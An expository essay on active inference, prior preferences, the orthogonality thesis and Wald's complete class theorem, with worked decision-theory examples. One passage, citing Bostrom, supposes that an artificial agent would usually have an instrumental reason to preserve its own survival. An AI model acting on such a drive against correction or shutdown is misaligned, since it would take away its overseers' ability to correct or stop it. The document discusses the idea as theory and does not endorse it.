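# Arbitrary prior preferences and the complete class theorem in active inference

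## Active inference, prior preferences and the orthogonality thesis

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from theoretical neuroscience, whose best-known proponent is Karl Friston of University College London. In this theory, perceiving and acting both reduce the same quantity, free energy, which roughly measures how badly an agent's model of the world accounts for what the agent senses. The agent can reduce it by revising the model or by acting until its sensations fit the model. The theory is based on the free energy principle, the more general claim that any system that persists as a distinct thing can be described as minimizing free energy.

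Active inference represents an agent's goals as "prior preferences", a probability distribution over the outcomes the agent expects to obtain. These preferences play the role of a utility function in economics or a reward signal in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The distribution could seemingly favor any outcome, which bears on the orthogonality thesis, a disputed claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that an agent's intelligence does not determine its ultimate goals. If every agent minimizes free energy, perhaps all agents share one goal, which would count against the thesis. Or perhaps minimizing free energy is compatible with any goal and so favors none.

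### Surprise and variational free energy

An active inference agent cannot observe the state of the world directly. It has observations, o, and a generative model, P(o, s), which is a joint probability distribution over observations and the hidden states, s, that cause them. The model is the product of the likelihood, P(o|s), which is the probability of each observation given each state, and the prior over states, P(s), which is the probability of each state before the agent makes an observation.

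Surprise, as Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, define it, is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the model, -ln P(o). It is not a feeling. An observation with probability 1 carries no surprise, and one with probability 0.01 carries about 4.6 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). To compute P(o) exactly, the agent would have to add up P(o|s)P(s) over every possible state, and in any realistic model there are far too many. So it works with an approximate belief about the hidden states, Q(s), and minimizes variational free energy:

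F = KL[Q(s) || P(s|o)] - ln P(o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two match and never negative, so F never falls below surprise, and the gap between them equals the error in the agent's belief. The right-hand side of the formula contains the two quantities that the agent could not compute, but F also equals KL[Q(s) || P(s)] minus the average of ln P(o|s) under Q, which requires only the agent's belief and its model.

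A hypothetical example illustrates the bound. A woman thinks she has a 10 percent chance of having a fever. Her thermometer reads high for 90 percent of people with a fever and 20 percent of people without one. A high reading therefore has probability 0.27 and a surprise of 1.31 nats, and after seeing one she should believe she has a one-in-three chance of fever. If she ignores the reading and stays at 10 percent, F is 1.46 nats. If she overreacts and moves to 50 percent, F is 1.37. At one third, F equals the surprise, 1.31, and no further change in her belief can lower it. A normal reading would have a surprise of only 0.31 nats, but she would have to act to get one.

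### Expected free energy

Future observations have not arrived yet, so an agent cannot compute F for a plan it has not carried out. It scores the plan by expected free energy instead:

G(plan) = -E[ln P(o|C)] - expected information gain

E is an average over the outcomes the agent predicts if it follows the plan. Lower scores are better. P(o|C) is the distribution of prior preferences, where C stands for some desired state of affairs. The first term is small when the plan leads to outcomes the preferences make probable. Writers on active inference call E[ln P(o|C)] extrinsic or pragmatic value. The second term contains the epistemic value, the amount by which the agent expects the outcomes to change its beliefs about hidden states. C does not appear in this term, so an agent with completely flat preferences still has a reason to explore. Sajid and colleagues count this as a main difference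 from reinforcement learning.

Parr and Friston (2018), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, argue by reductio that an agent should minimize G. If action makes prior beliefs come true and also minimizes free energy, then the only prior belief about its own conduct that the agent can consistently hold is that it will choose plans with low expected free energy. Sajid and colleagues repeat the argument but admit that it does not fix the formula for G. They mention a rival formula that produces agents that don't value information. They set it aside because they want to model curious agents, so even the fixed half of G is partly a modeling choice.

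The two terms also rearrange into a sum of "risk" and "ambiguity". Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about what the agent will observe in a given state. In this form, the preferences look like a target to match. Sajid and colleagues say that a reward maximizer tries to spend all its time in the single best state, while an active inference agent tries to visit outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities. They concede that this contrast is in one sense false, since a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a preference distribution.

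### A goal written as a prediction

Human core temperature stays near 37°C. Under the free energy principle, as *Active inference goes to school* presents it, this is an "expected" state for a creature with a human body, and action brings the body back towards such states when it strays. *Consciousness in active inference* treats quantities that must stay within bounds for an organism to live, such as core temperature and blood pH, as prior preferences of high precision, meaning narrow distributions that allow little deviation. Heart rate has a looser distribution because it needs to rise when an animal is running from a predator.

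Suppose someone steps outside in January in a shirt. Her body predicts warmth, but her skin signals cold. Revising the prediction to expect cold would remove the mismatch, but her narrow preference for warmth prevents this. So she shivers, goes back in and puts on a coat, which makes the prediction come true. In this theory, having warmth as a goal means only that she predicts warmth and acts to make the prediction true.

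Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her preferences give 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. She expects to feel warm with probability 0.2 without the coat and 0.95 with it, and she would learn equally much from either plan. The first term of G is then 1.86 without the coat and 0.22 with it, so she wears the coat. If the preferences are swapped, so that cold gets 0.9, the values become 0.54 and 2.19, and she goes without it. Her knowledge of coats and weather is the same in both cases.

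### Two things called "prior"

The word "prior" has two meanings here, and much of the confusion in this area comes from mixing them up. The prior over states, P(s), is a forecast, while the prior preferences, P(o|C), are a target. On a winter morning a man can, without contradiction, be almost certain that his bedroom is cold and "expect" just as firmly, in the other sense, to be warm. A thermometer reading can correct his forecast, but it leaves his target unchanged and gives him a reason to light the stove. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* describes this as a difference in direction of fit, since beliefs do well when they adjust to the world and desires do well when the world adjusts to them. It argues that this distinction disappears in accounts that explain behavior with a single predictive model. It also reports a separate objection from critics that predictions seem to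 lack the motivational force of desires, unless one makes implausible assumptions about how many predictions are wired in or how specific they are.

The forecast and the target play different roles in the calculation. They can't always be told apart by whether they range over states or outcomes, because the target can be defined over states too. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) simulated agents that had to cross a three-by-three grid, and they defined the preferences over states, which were the squares. Each agent therefore had two kinds of distribution over the same nine squares. One held its beliefs about where a plan would take it, which changed as it learned. The other encoded where it ought to be, which the researchers fixed in advance.

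The literature does not consistently distinguish prior beliefs from preferences. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* uses "prior beliefs" both for what the world is like and for the outcomes a person hopes to reach, though it then settles on "goals" for the latter. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* equates priors over hidden states with preferences or goals. Even Sajid and colleagues use log P(o) in two senses. P(o) follows from the likelihood and the prior over states in their definition of surprise, but in their account of preferences it is a softmax of utility, which exponentiates the utility of each outcome and rescales the results to add up to one.

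Active inference's merger of forecast and target is partly deliberate. If an organism's model gives high probability to 37°C because organisms of its kind are nearly always at 37°C, its forecast is also its target, and keeping warm is the same as avoiding surprise. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, explain the drawback of this merger. Inference about states, actions and observations is "value-free" until someone adds a bias towards valuable outcomes. Active inference builds that bias into the model, so the model predicts that the agent's preferences will come true. Control as inference, a related framework from reinforcement learning, keeps the model of the world unbiased and adds a separate variable that marks a step as optimal.

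Active inference does not require merging preferences with beliefs. Parr and Friston compare two versions. In the one that uses expected free energy, preferences are not part of the generative model and enter only through the agent's prior over plans. In the one that uses generalised free energy, preferences are part of the model and make the agent's beliefs about the future more optimistic. The rule for choosing among plans has the same form in both.

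Several recent papers separate preferences from the predictive model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) and *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) both multiply a predictive model by a distinct preference factor and by further "epistemic" factors that make the agent seek information. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) goes further and objects to the vocabulary of priors, saying that desired outcomes "should not be viewed as a priori knowledge". Other recent papers keep the older language. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning, and *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) says that active inference treats the symmetry between beliefs and preferences as constitutive of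 agency.

### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For most people, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal, because they do it to stay out of trouble. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, criticizes the book for never defining "final goal" and suggests that a goal is final if everything else the agent does is tailored to achieving it.

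Survival can be a final or an instrumental goal. Humans often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, as Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will*. A designer could build an artificial agent that places no final value on survival, but the agent would still usually have an instrumental reason to survive, because it can do more to achieve its goals if it survives.

In active inference, the closest thing to a final goal is whatever the prior preferences, P(o|C), favor, because the formula scores plans against these preferences and contains no further reason for them. This is an interpretation, and Torresan and colleagues use "final goal" differently, to mean the last square on the agent's route. In some of their agents, the preferences also include the squares along the way.

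Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. He allows for small exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

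The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents can exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that he means logical possibility and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard in practice. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, states it as an existence claim, "there exists at least one possible agent such that", over the whole space of designs. The thesis doesn't require every architecture to suit every goal, and it doesn't imply anything about which agents people are likely to build. His strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that pursuing a goal brings no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both as impractical theoretical constructions and as physically possible machines.

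To contradict the orthogonality thesis, one needs what Yudkowsky calls an "inevitablist" claim, such as the claim that any AI, however it is built, will come to have its own survival as its only final goal.

### The question and the three-step argument

The free energy principle may fit all agents so easily that it tells us very little about what any of them wants, though it can sound like a claim that they all share a final goal. Parr and Friston start from the fact that living things persist, which means that they occupy a small share of their possible states with high probability. Surprise averaged over time is entropy, and from this they conclude that every biological system must keep its surprise low. *The two conceptions of active inference* separates a physical theory of agency from an architecture that particular brains or machines may implement. If the physical theory is true, human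 behavior conforms to it trivially, because humans are agents.

If free energy minimization describes every agent, it could give them all the same final goal or no particular final goal. The argument for the second possibility has three steps.

1. Preferences are free. The formula for G needs some distribution P(o|C) and does not supply one. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* shows how prior beliefs can replace cost functions, and *A formal model of interpersonal inference* uses a softmax to turn an agent's returns into prior beliefs about where it will end up. Torresan and colleagues compare the choice of a preference distribution to the design of a reward function.
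2. Some prior fits any behavior. The support for this step is the complete class theorem, a result in statistical decision theory on which, under stated conditions, every decision rule that no other rule dominates is optimal for some prior or is a limit of such rules.
3. So no goal is implied. If the formula accepts any preferences, and any behavior is optimal under some prior, then learning that an agent minimizes free energy does not rule out any final goal.

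The third step is an inference from the other two, and none of the works above draws it in this form. Torresan and colleagues come closest when they deny that goal-directedness emerges from free energy minimization "tout court" (alone). The opposing view is that the minimization is itself the goal, because an agent that reduces surprise acts to gather evidence for its own model ("self-evidencing").

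The weak point in the argument is the link between its first two steps. In step one, the target, P(o|C), can be chosen freely. In the complete class theorem, the prior is a forecast, a distribution over states of the world, and the loss function, which measures how bad each result would be, is already fixed. A defender of the argument has to show that freedom to choose the forecast also gives freedom to choose the target, or drop the theorem and rely on step one alone.

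## What the complete class theorem proves

The claim that some prior fits any behavior comes from a theorem about statistical decisions. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a general theory of how to act on limited data. In one of his examples, an inspector tests a sample from a batch of manufactured goods, then has to accept or reject the batch without knowing what share of it is defective. She could use many different procedures to decide, and Wald's theorems narrow down the ones she needs to consider.

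A Bayes rule is a procedure that minimizes average loss under some prior over the possible states of the world. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, for every procedure that is not a Bayes rule, some Bayes rule does at least as well whatever the true state is.

Wald did not assume that the inspector has a prior. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he remarks that in many problems one can't postulate a prior distribution, or the experimenter doesn't know it, and that he discusses Bayes rules mainly because they enter into his basic results. The prior in a complete class theorem is therefore a set of weights under which a rule is optimal, and the person who follows the rule may not believe that prior or even know of it.

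### Loss, risk and admissibility

A decision problem consists of possible states s, possible actions a, possible observations o, the probability P(o|s) of each observation in each state, and a loss function L(s, a), which gives the cost of each action in each state. A decision rule d assigns an action to every observation, and it may do so at random. The risk of the rule in a state is the loss it leads to there on average:

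R(s, d) = sum over o of P(o|s) L(s, d(o))

The risk function of a rule gives its risk in every state. It involves no prior.

Suppose a gardener keeps lemon trees in pots on a terrace, and the coming night will be either mild or frosty. She can leave the trees out, carry them indoors, or cover them with a thin sheet that is a nuisance to put on and hardly keeps out the cold. With invented numbers, her losses are:

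| Action | Mild night | Frosty night |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the trees out | 0 | 4 |
| Carry them indoors | 3 | 0 |
| Cover them with the sheet | 2.5 | 3 |

In the evening she hears a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time on both mild and frosty nights. If she follows it, leaving the trees out after a mild forecast and carrying them in after a frosty one, her risk is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on mild nights and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on frosty nights. A gardener who always does the opposite has risks of 2.4 and 3.2.

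One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. For example, following the forecast dominates doing the opposite. A rule is admissible if no rule dominates it. Admissibility is a weak requirement. Even a gardener who ignores every forecast and always leaves her trees out has an admissible rule, because no other rule has zero risk on mild nights.

Ranking admissible rules requires a prior. The Bayes risk of a rule is its risk averaged over the states, weighted by their prior probabilities, and a rule is Bayes-optimal under a prior if no rule has a lower Bayes risk. Following the forecast is Bayes-optimal if the prior probability of a mild night is from 0.25 to about 0.84. Below that range the gardener should always carry the trees in, and above it she should always leave them out.

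A class of rules is complete if, for every rule outside the class, some rule inside it dominates that rule. Complete class theorems give conditions under which the Bayes rules, alone or together with their limits, form a complete class.

### The proof for finitely many states

*On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory* (Chaganty, 1986) sets out the finite theory, following a 1967 textbook by the statistician Thomas Ferguson. The central result is that if the number of states is finite, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The proof is geometric and, with two states, can be drawn on paper.

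Each rule is a point on a graph, with its risk in the first state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the second state on the vertical axis. All these points together form the risk set. Without a forecast, the gardener's three actions are the points (0, 4), (3, 0) and (2.5, 3).

The gardener can also choose between rules at random. If she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to leave the trees out or carry them in, her risk is halfway between the risks of those two rules, at (1.5, 2). By biasing the coin, she can reach any other point on the line segment between them. The same holds for any pair of rules, so the risk set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

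Suppose x is the point of an admissible rule, and let Q be the set of points strictly lower than x in every coordinate. No rule has its point in Q, because such a rule would dominate the admissible one. So x lies on the lower boundary of the risk set.

Both Q and the risk set are convex, and they do not overlap. The separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, implies that a straight line runs between them (with three states it is a plane, and with more a hyperplane). In symbols, there are weights w, not all zero, such that

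w · y ≤ w · z for every point y in Q and every point z in the risk set

where w · y is the sum of the coordinates of y, each multiplied by its weight. None of the weights can be negative. If the first one were, one could pick points in Q with lower and lower first coordinates, w · y would grow without limit, and the inequality would fail. Since the weights are non-negative and at least one is positive, dividing them by their sum turns them into a probability distribution.

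This distribution is the prior. Q contains points arbitrarily close to x, so w · x is also no greater than w · z for any z in the risk set. Since w · x is the Bayes risk of the admissible rule under the prior w, no rule has a lower Bayes risk, which completes the proof.

In the gardener's case without a forecast, the lower boundary is the segment from (0, 4) to (3, 0). The line through this segment has weights 4/7 and 3/7. If a mild night has probability 4/7, leaving the trees out and carrying them in both have an expected loss of 12/7, or about 1.71. Leaving them out is optimal when the probability of a mild night is 4/7 or more, and carrying them in is optimal when it is 4/7 or less. The sheet is never optimal because its point, (2.5, 3), is above the boundary. The coin toss, at (1.5, 2), has a lower expected loss on both kinds of night.

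Neither of the other two actions alone dominates the sheet, because leaving the trees out is worse on a frosty night and carrying them in is worse on a mild one. If the gardener could not randomize, the sheet would be admissible even though no prior would make it optimal. The theorem therefore depends on letting the agent randomize, or at least on comparing its behavior with that of an agent who can.

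The proof shows that a suitable prior exists, and often there are many. Where the lower boundary of the risk set has a corner, lines of many slopes touch the set there without cutting into it. The rule of following the forecast is at such a corner, so a range of priors fits it.

### What the finite theorem requires

The result that every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior requires randomized rules and finitely many states but, as Chaganty notes, no condition on the risk set. Completeness is a stronger claim, since it requires that every non-Bayes rule be dominated by some Bayes rule. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives an example where completeness fails. There is one state, and the agent's loss is the number it picks, which must be greater than 0 and at most 1. Picking half that number would always give a smaller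 loss, so no rule is admissible or Bayes-optimal. The class of Bayes rules is therefore empty and cannot be complete.

Ferguson's textbook theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the risk set is bounded from below (no risk falls below some fixed number) and closed from below (the set contains its lower boundary points). The example violates the second assumption because 0 is missing from its risk set. Chaganty replaces boundedness with the weaker assumption that at least one lower boundary point exists. The theorem is sometimes misquoted as requiring a closed "sample space", the set of possible observations, instead of a risk set that is closed from below.

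Bayes rules are not always admissible. Duanmu and Roy note that, with finitely many states, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive probability. A dogmatic prior, which gives some state zero probability, can make a dominated rule Bayes-optimal. Suppose the gardener has a fourth option, to soak the trees before leaving them out, with losses of 0 on a mild night and 5 on a frosty one. Leaving them out dry dominates this. But if she is certain that the night will be mild, both options have an expected loss of zero, so soaking the trees is Bayes-optimal too. Even a dogmatic prior cannot make the sheet Bayes-optimal, however.

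Applying the theorem to active inference also requires reinterpreting its terms, because an active inference agent acts to change the state of the world, while in Wald's problems the statistician's decision does not change which state is true. One option, which is not part of Wald's theory, is to let "state" mean a full description of an environment, including how it responds to each action, and to let "action" mean a whole course of conduct. The prior that the theorem provides is then still a forecast, in the form of a distribution over possible environments.

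### Infinitely many states

Someone measures a position on a line with an instrument whose errors are normally distributed with variance 1, and she reports the reading as her estimate. The true position could be any real number, and her loss is the squared error. Duanmu and Roy point out that her rule is admissible but that no prior makes it Bayes-optimal.

Suppose her prior is a normal distribution centered on zero with variance K. Her best estimate is then the reading multiplied by K/(K + 1). With K = 1 she should report half the reading, and with K = 99 she should report 99 percent of it. The wider the prior, the closer the best estimate comes to the reading, but it never reaches it. A perfectly flat prior over the entire number line would make the two equal, but its total probability would be infinite, so statisticians call it improper.

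One way to restore the link between admissible rules and Bayes rules is to impose stronger conditions. Wald's theorems for ordinary Bayes rules assume, roughly, that the sets of states and actions are compact (they are bounded and include their edges) and that losses and risks vary continuously. Estimating a quantity that could be any real number violates the compactness condition.

A second way is to allow rules that are Bayes only in a limit. Wald calls a rule Bayes "in the wide sense" if, along some sequence of priors, the gap between its Bayes risk and the lowest possible Bayes risk shrinks to zero. He proves that, under one set of assumptions, these rules form a complete class among the rules with bounded risk. With one more assumption, the ordinary Bayes rules do too. Later theorems, which Duanmu and Roy survey, show that under other conditions every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes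 rules whose priors each put all their probability on finitely many states.

*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) extends the number system so that a prior can give a state an infinitesimal weight, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The paper shows that a rule is admissible exactly when it is Bayes-optimal, among the ordinary rules, under a prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal weight. This result needs no compactness or continuity, but the set of available rules must still be convex. The many conditions in the older theorems therefore come mostly from requiring ordinary probabilities. All of these results still require the rule to be admissible.

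### Behavior that no prior explains

Admissibility depends on the loss function, and once the loss function is fixed, a great deal of behavior is inadmissible. The contrary gardener and the gardener who uses the sheet are two examples. Applying Wald's theory to the choice between two hypotheses gives another.

Wald considers an experimenter who takes a fixed number of observations and then accepts one of two hypotheses, with a loss of 1 for accepting the wrong one. The Bayes rule is to divide the probability of the data under the second hypothesis by their probability under the first, and to accept the second if this ratio exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the prior probability of the first hypothesis divided by that of the second. Wald states that these rules, taken over all thresholds, form a complete class.

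Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80 percent of the time, and a man tosses it ten times before deciding which. Every threshold amounts to a minimum number of heads for calling the coin biased. If his minimum is seven, he calls a fair coin biased 17 percent of the time and a biased coin fair 12 percent of the time. This is Bayes-optimal if his prior probability for a fair coin is between about 30 and 63 percent. Suppose another man calls the coin biased whenever the number of heads is even. He is wrong about half the time whether the coin is fair or biased. His rule is well defined, but no prior makes it optimal.

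Rules that fail the test can also be sensible. The statistician Charles Stein discovered an example in 1955. Someone measures three unrelated quantities, such as the depth of a pond, the age of a tree and the weight of a parcel, in units that give each measurement error a variance of 1. She reports the readings unchanged. If her loss is the sum of the three squared errors, her risk is 3 whatever the true values are.

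A stranger rule has lower risk. It divides 1 by the sum of the squares of the three readings and shrinks each reading by that fraction. If the readings are 2, 1 and 2, the squares add up to 9, so each estimate is 8/9 of its reading. The rule's risk is below 3 whatever the true values are, and it is 2 when they are all zero. Reporting the readings is therefore inadmissible for three quantities, although it is admissible for one or two.

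The result seems absurd because the weight of a parcel carries no information about the depth of a pond. The loss function connects them by adding the errors together, so a rule can offset a worse estimate of one quantity with better estimates of the others. If the woman cared only about the pond, reporting its reading would be admissible again. Her behavior is the same in both cases, so whether the theorem covers it depends only on the loss function.

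In Stein's example, reporting the three readings is a limit of Bayes rules, for the same reason as in the single case. Duanmu and Roy cite Stein's work to show that such a limit can be neither admissible nor Bayes-optimal. The theorem must therefore include some inadmissible rules when it includes limits, which it needs to cover all admissible ones.

### What a free loss function adds

Suppose now that the gardener enjoys draping the sheet over her trees and doesn't mind whether they survive, so using the sheet has a loss of 0 on both kinds of night. The other losses stay the same. Using the sheet, which was not optimal under any prior before, is now optimal under every prior, because its expected loss is always 0 and none of her losses is negative.

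The same method works for the contrary gardener. If she wants her trees to suffer, leaving them out might have a loss of 4 on a mild night and 0 on a frosty one, and carrying them in a loss of 0 on a mild night and 3 on a frosty one. Leaving them out when frost is forecast and carrying them in when it isn't then has a risk of 0.8 on mild nights and 0.6 on frosty ones. This rule is Bayes-optimal if she thinks both kinds of night are equally likely.

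Describing any behavior as optimal therefore requires the freedom to choose the loss function as well as the prior. But with that freedom, the theorem is unnecessary. If every action has the same loss in every state, every rule is optimal under every prior, which can be shown without geometry. The theorem is interesting because it shows that, even with a fixed loss function, every admissible rule is optimal under some prior.

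But suppose the forecast were a coin toss with no connection to the weather. Some loss functions over states and actions would make it harmless for the gardener to follow this forecast, but none could make following it strictly better than ignoring it. For that, the loss would have to depend on the forecast itself, as a utility function over whole histories can.

### Trading the prior against the loss

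A prior and a loss function affect a decision only through their product. After an observation o, the best action is the one with the lowest value of

sum over s of P(o|s) P(s) L(s, a)

and the prior P(s) appears in this formula only as a multiplier of L(s, a). If one person's prior for a state is twice another's and her losses in that state are half as large, the difference cancels out.

Two gardeners, Anna and Beth, have not yet heard a forecast. Anna gives a mild night a probability of 0.8, and her losses are the original ones, (0, 4) for leaving the trees out and (3, 0) for carrying them in. Beth gives both kinds of night a probability of 0.5, and her losses for the same two actions are (0, 1.6) and (4.8, 0). Both women have an expected loss of 0.8 for leaving the trees out and 2.4 for carrying them in, so both leave them out.

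If they hear a forecast of frost, Anna and Beth both change their minds and carry the trees in. Anna now gives a mild night a probability of 0.5, and Beth gives it 0.2. They disagree about the weather both before and after the forecast, but no one could tell that from any record of what they do with their trees.

The man with the coin shows the same ambiguity. Suppose he calls it biased only after eight or more heads. He may have started 63 to 87 percent confident that it was fair, or he may have started at even odds and cared 1.7 to 6.9 times as much about wrongly calling a fair coin biased as about calling a biased coin fair.

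In general, we can replace one prior with another by multiplying the losses in each state by that state's old probability and dividing by its new one, as long as neither probability is zero. This changes all the losses in a state by the same factor, so it never alters which of two actions is better in that state. For Beth to match Anna's view of the sheet, its losses have to be (4, 1.2). If Beth tosses a coin between her other two actions, her expected losses are (2.4, 0.8), which is still better on both kinds of night.

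This exchange shows exactly how much freedom the choice of prior brings. Changing the prior has the same effect on behavior as raising or lowering the stakes in each state. It can make the gardener act as if frost hardly mattered, or as if nothing else did, but it cannot make her prefer damaged trees to healthy ones, because that would reverse the order of her losses within a state. By this calculation, choosing the forecast gives only part of the freedom of choosing the target. It can set how much each state matters, but not what the agent wants in that state.

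### Two wordings in active inference

Papers on active inference state the theorem in different ways, which affects what follows from it. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) write in *What is value* that any admissible decision rule is Bayes-optimal "for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function", with the word "behavior" in parentheses after "decision rule". They add that the pair need not be unique, as the example of Anna and Beth illustrates. They regard replacing cost functions with prior beliefs as one way to resolve this ambiguity.

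Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) apply the theorem to a class of neural networks in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*. They write that for any pair of an admissible decision rule and a cost function, some generative model with prior beliefs makes the decisions Bayes-optimal. Here the cost function is given, and only the model and its priors remain to be found.

The second wording is closer to what Wald and his successors proved, except that the theorem holds fixed the likelihood, P(o|s), which is part of the generative model. Letting the likelihood vary allows more behavior to count as optimal. The contrary gardener becomes optimal with her original losses if, in her model, the forecast is wrong 80 percent of the time. The gardener with the sheet does not, because her beliefs about forecasts only affect the probability she assigns to a mild night, and the sheet is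 not the best action at any probability. Isomura and colleagues add that the theorem does not specify the form of the generative model, so they have to choose one themselves.

The first wording is true but much weaker. If the cost function can vary along with the prior, the word "admissible" excludes nothing, since every rule is admissible under a constant cost function. Any behavior is then Bayes-optimal for some pair of prior and cost function, but this follows from the freedom to choose the cost function and doesn't require Wald's theorem.

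The slogan that any behavior is optimal under some prior takes "any behavior" from Friston and colleagues' wording and "some prior" from Isomura and colleagues', but neither wording supports the whole slogan. Friston and colleagues' wording comes closer because it can be read as covering any behavior, but only if the cost function can also be chosen freely. Isomura and colleagues' wording requires only that the model and prior can be chosen freely, but it covers only admissible behavior.

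The second step of the argument can therefore cover all behavior only if the loss function can vary. In active inference, prior preferences largely serve as the loss function, so the second step would then depend on the first step's claim that those preferences are arbitrary.

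## The view that prior preferences are free parameters

A free parameter is a quantity that a theory uses without fixing its value. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, contains the masses of two bodies, which we have to measure before we can calculate the force between them. On one view of active inference, an agent's prior preferences are also free parameters. The theory describes how an agent with given preferences will act, and it allows any distribution P(o|C) to represent those preferences.

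In *Decision, Inference, and Information*, a review relating active inference to six other frameworks, Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) describe the preference distribution as "fixed, exogenous", meaning that it comes from outside the model. They treat the minimization of expected free energy as a postulate about how agents choose, like the assumption in decision theory that agents maximize expected utility. They add that the form of expected free energy is not an arbitrary design choice, because it also emerges from the statistical physics of systems that interact with their surroundings. They do not derive any particular preferences from this physics, though they say that an agent prefers outcomes characteristic of the kind of system it is.

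### Turning rewards into preferences

The simplest argument for the view is the softmax recipe, which turns any reward function into preferences:

P(o|C) = exp(r(o)/T) / Z

Here r(o) is the reward for outcome o, T is a positive number called the temperature, and Z is the sum of exp(r(o)/T) over all outcomes. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a woman in a restaurant values chocolate cake at 3, apple pie at 1 and fruit salad at 0. With T = 1, her preferences are 0.84 for cake, 0.11 for pie and 0.04 for fruit salad. If she loved fruit salad and disliked cake, the rewards for those two would swap, and so would their probabilities. Adding 10 to every reward would change nothing, because the extra factor cancels. Sajid and colleagues use this recipe without a temperature, which amounts to T = 1, and note that it defines the logarithms of preferences only up to an additive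 constant. They also say that the reward attached to an outcome depends on the creature observing it, not on the environment, so it can differ between creatures or change over time in one creature.

The conversion also works in reverse. Any preferences that assign every outcome a nonzero probability can be produced by the reward function r(o) = T ln P(o|C). Sweeney and colleagues define utility as the logarithm of preferred probability, and *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) does the same for an agent's final state. Probabilities can't exceed one, so these utilities are never positive, but only the differences between them affect what the agent does.

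The modeller also has to choose the temperature. At T = 5, the woman's preferences flatten to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and at T = 0.5 they sharpen to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* uses the inverse temperature, β, and interprets it as a person's sensitivity to reward. It suggests that people may have reasons not to put all their probability on the best outcome, such as conserving a resource or sharing goods with others.

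In ordinary decision theory, dividing every reward by the same number never changes which plan is best, but it can in *The anatomy of choice*, which ranks plans by how closely their predicted final states match the preferred ones. A plan's value is its expected utility plus the entropy, or unpredictability, of its final states. Suppose the woman can order the cake or let the waiter decide, which gives her cake 80 percent of the time and pie 20 percent. At T = 1, ordering the cake has a value of -0.17 and letting the waiter decide has a value of -0.07, so she lets him decide. At T = 0.5, the values are -0.02 and -0.32, so she orders the cake, even though her ranking of the desserts hasn't changed.

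Both papers distinguish preferences from "precision", the agent's confidence in its plans. According to the 2013 paper, an advantage of active inference is that the agent infers this precision, which therefore has a unique best value, whereas other theories treat a similar quantity as a free parameter. The paper offers no such solution for goals, which the modeler specifies as a list of probabilities for the final state.

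### A policy written as a belief

The recipe starts from rewards. In their 2012 paper on value, Friston and colleagues start instead from a policy, a rule π that gives an action for every state, and turn it into a prior belief.

Their agent's generative model contains no actions. It has a likelihood, P(o|s), and a set of parameters, θ, that determine how one state leads to the next. An agent would normally have to learn these parameters. Here its prior puts all the probability on a single value of θ, chosen so that

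P(s'|s, θ) = P(s'|s, π(s))

where s' is the next state. The right-hand side is the probability of that state if someone in state s takes the action that π prescribes. The agent is therefore certain that the world will change just as it would if someone were following π.

The agent then uses its observations to work out which state it is in. Observations can't change its belief about θ, because Bayes' rule never gives probability to a value that started with none. This belief has the form of a forecast of how the world will change, but it works as a target in practice because no evidence can correct it.

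The agent knows how likely each action is to produce each observation. Finally, it takes the action whose observations will be least surprising, on average, given the state it expects to be in next.

Suppose a man leaves his office and π is the policy of walking home. He expects to see the bridge on the way. He will see the bridge if he turns left and the railway station if he turns right, so he turns left. This calculation includes no reward for being at home.

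Friston and colleagues assume that π is optimal for some reward function, and they claim only to reproduce optimal policies. But the reward function is used only to select π at the start, and none of the later steps requires π to be optimal. The paper does not say that the same construction would work for a bad policy, but this follows from its equations. If π were to walk to the station and back all night, the man would expect to see the station and turn right.

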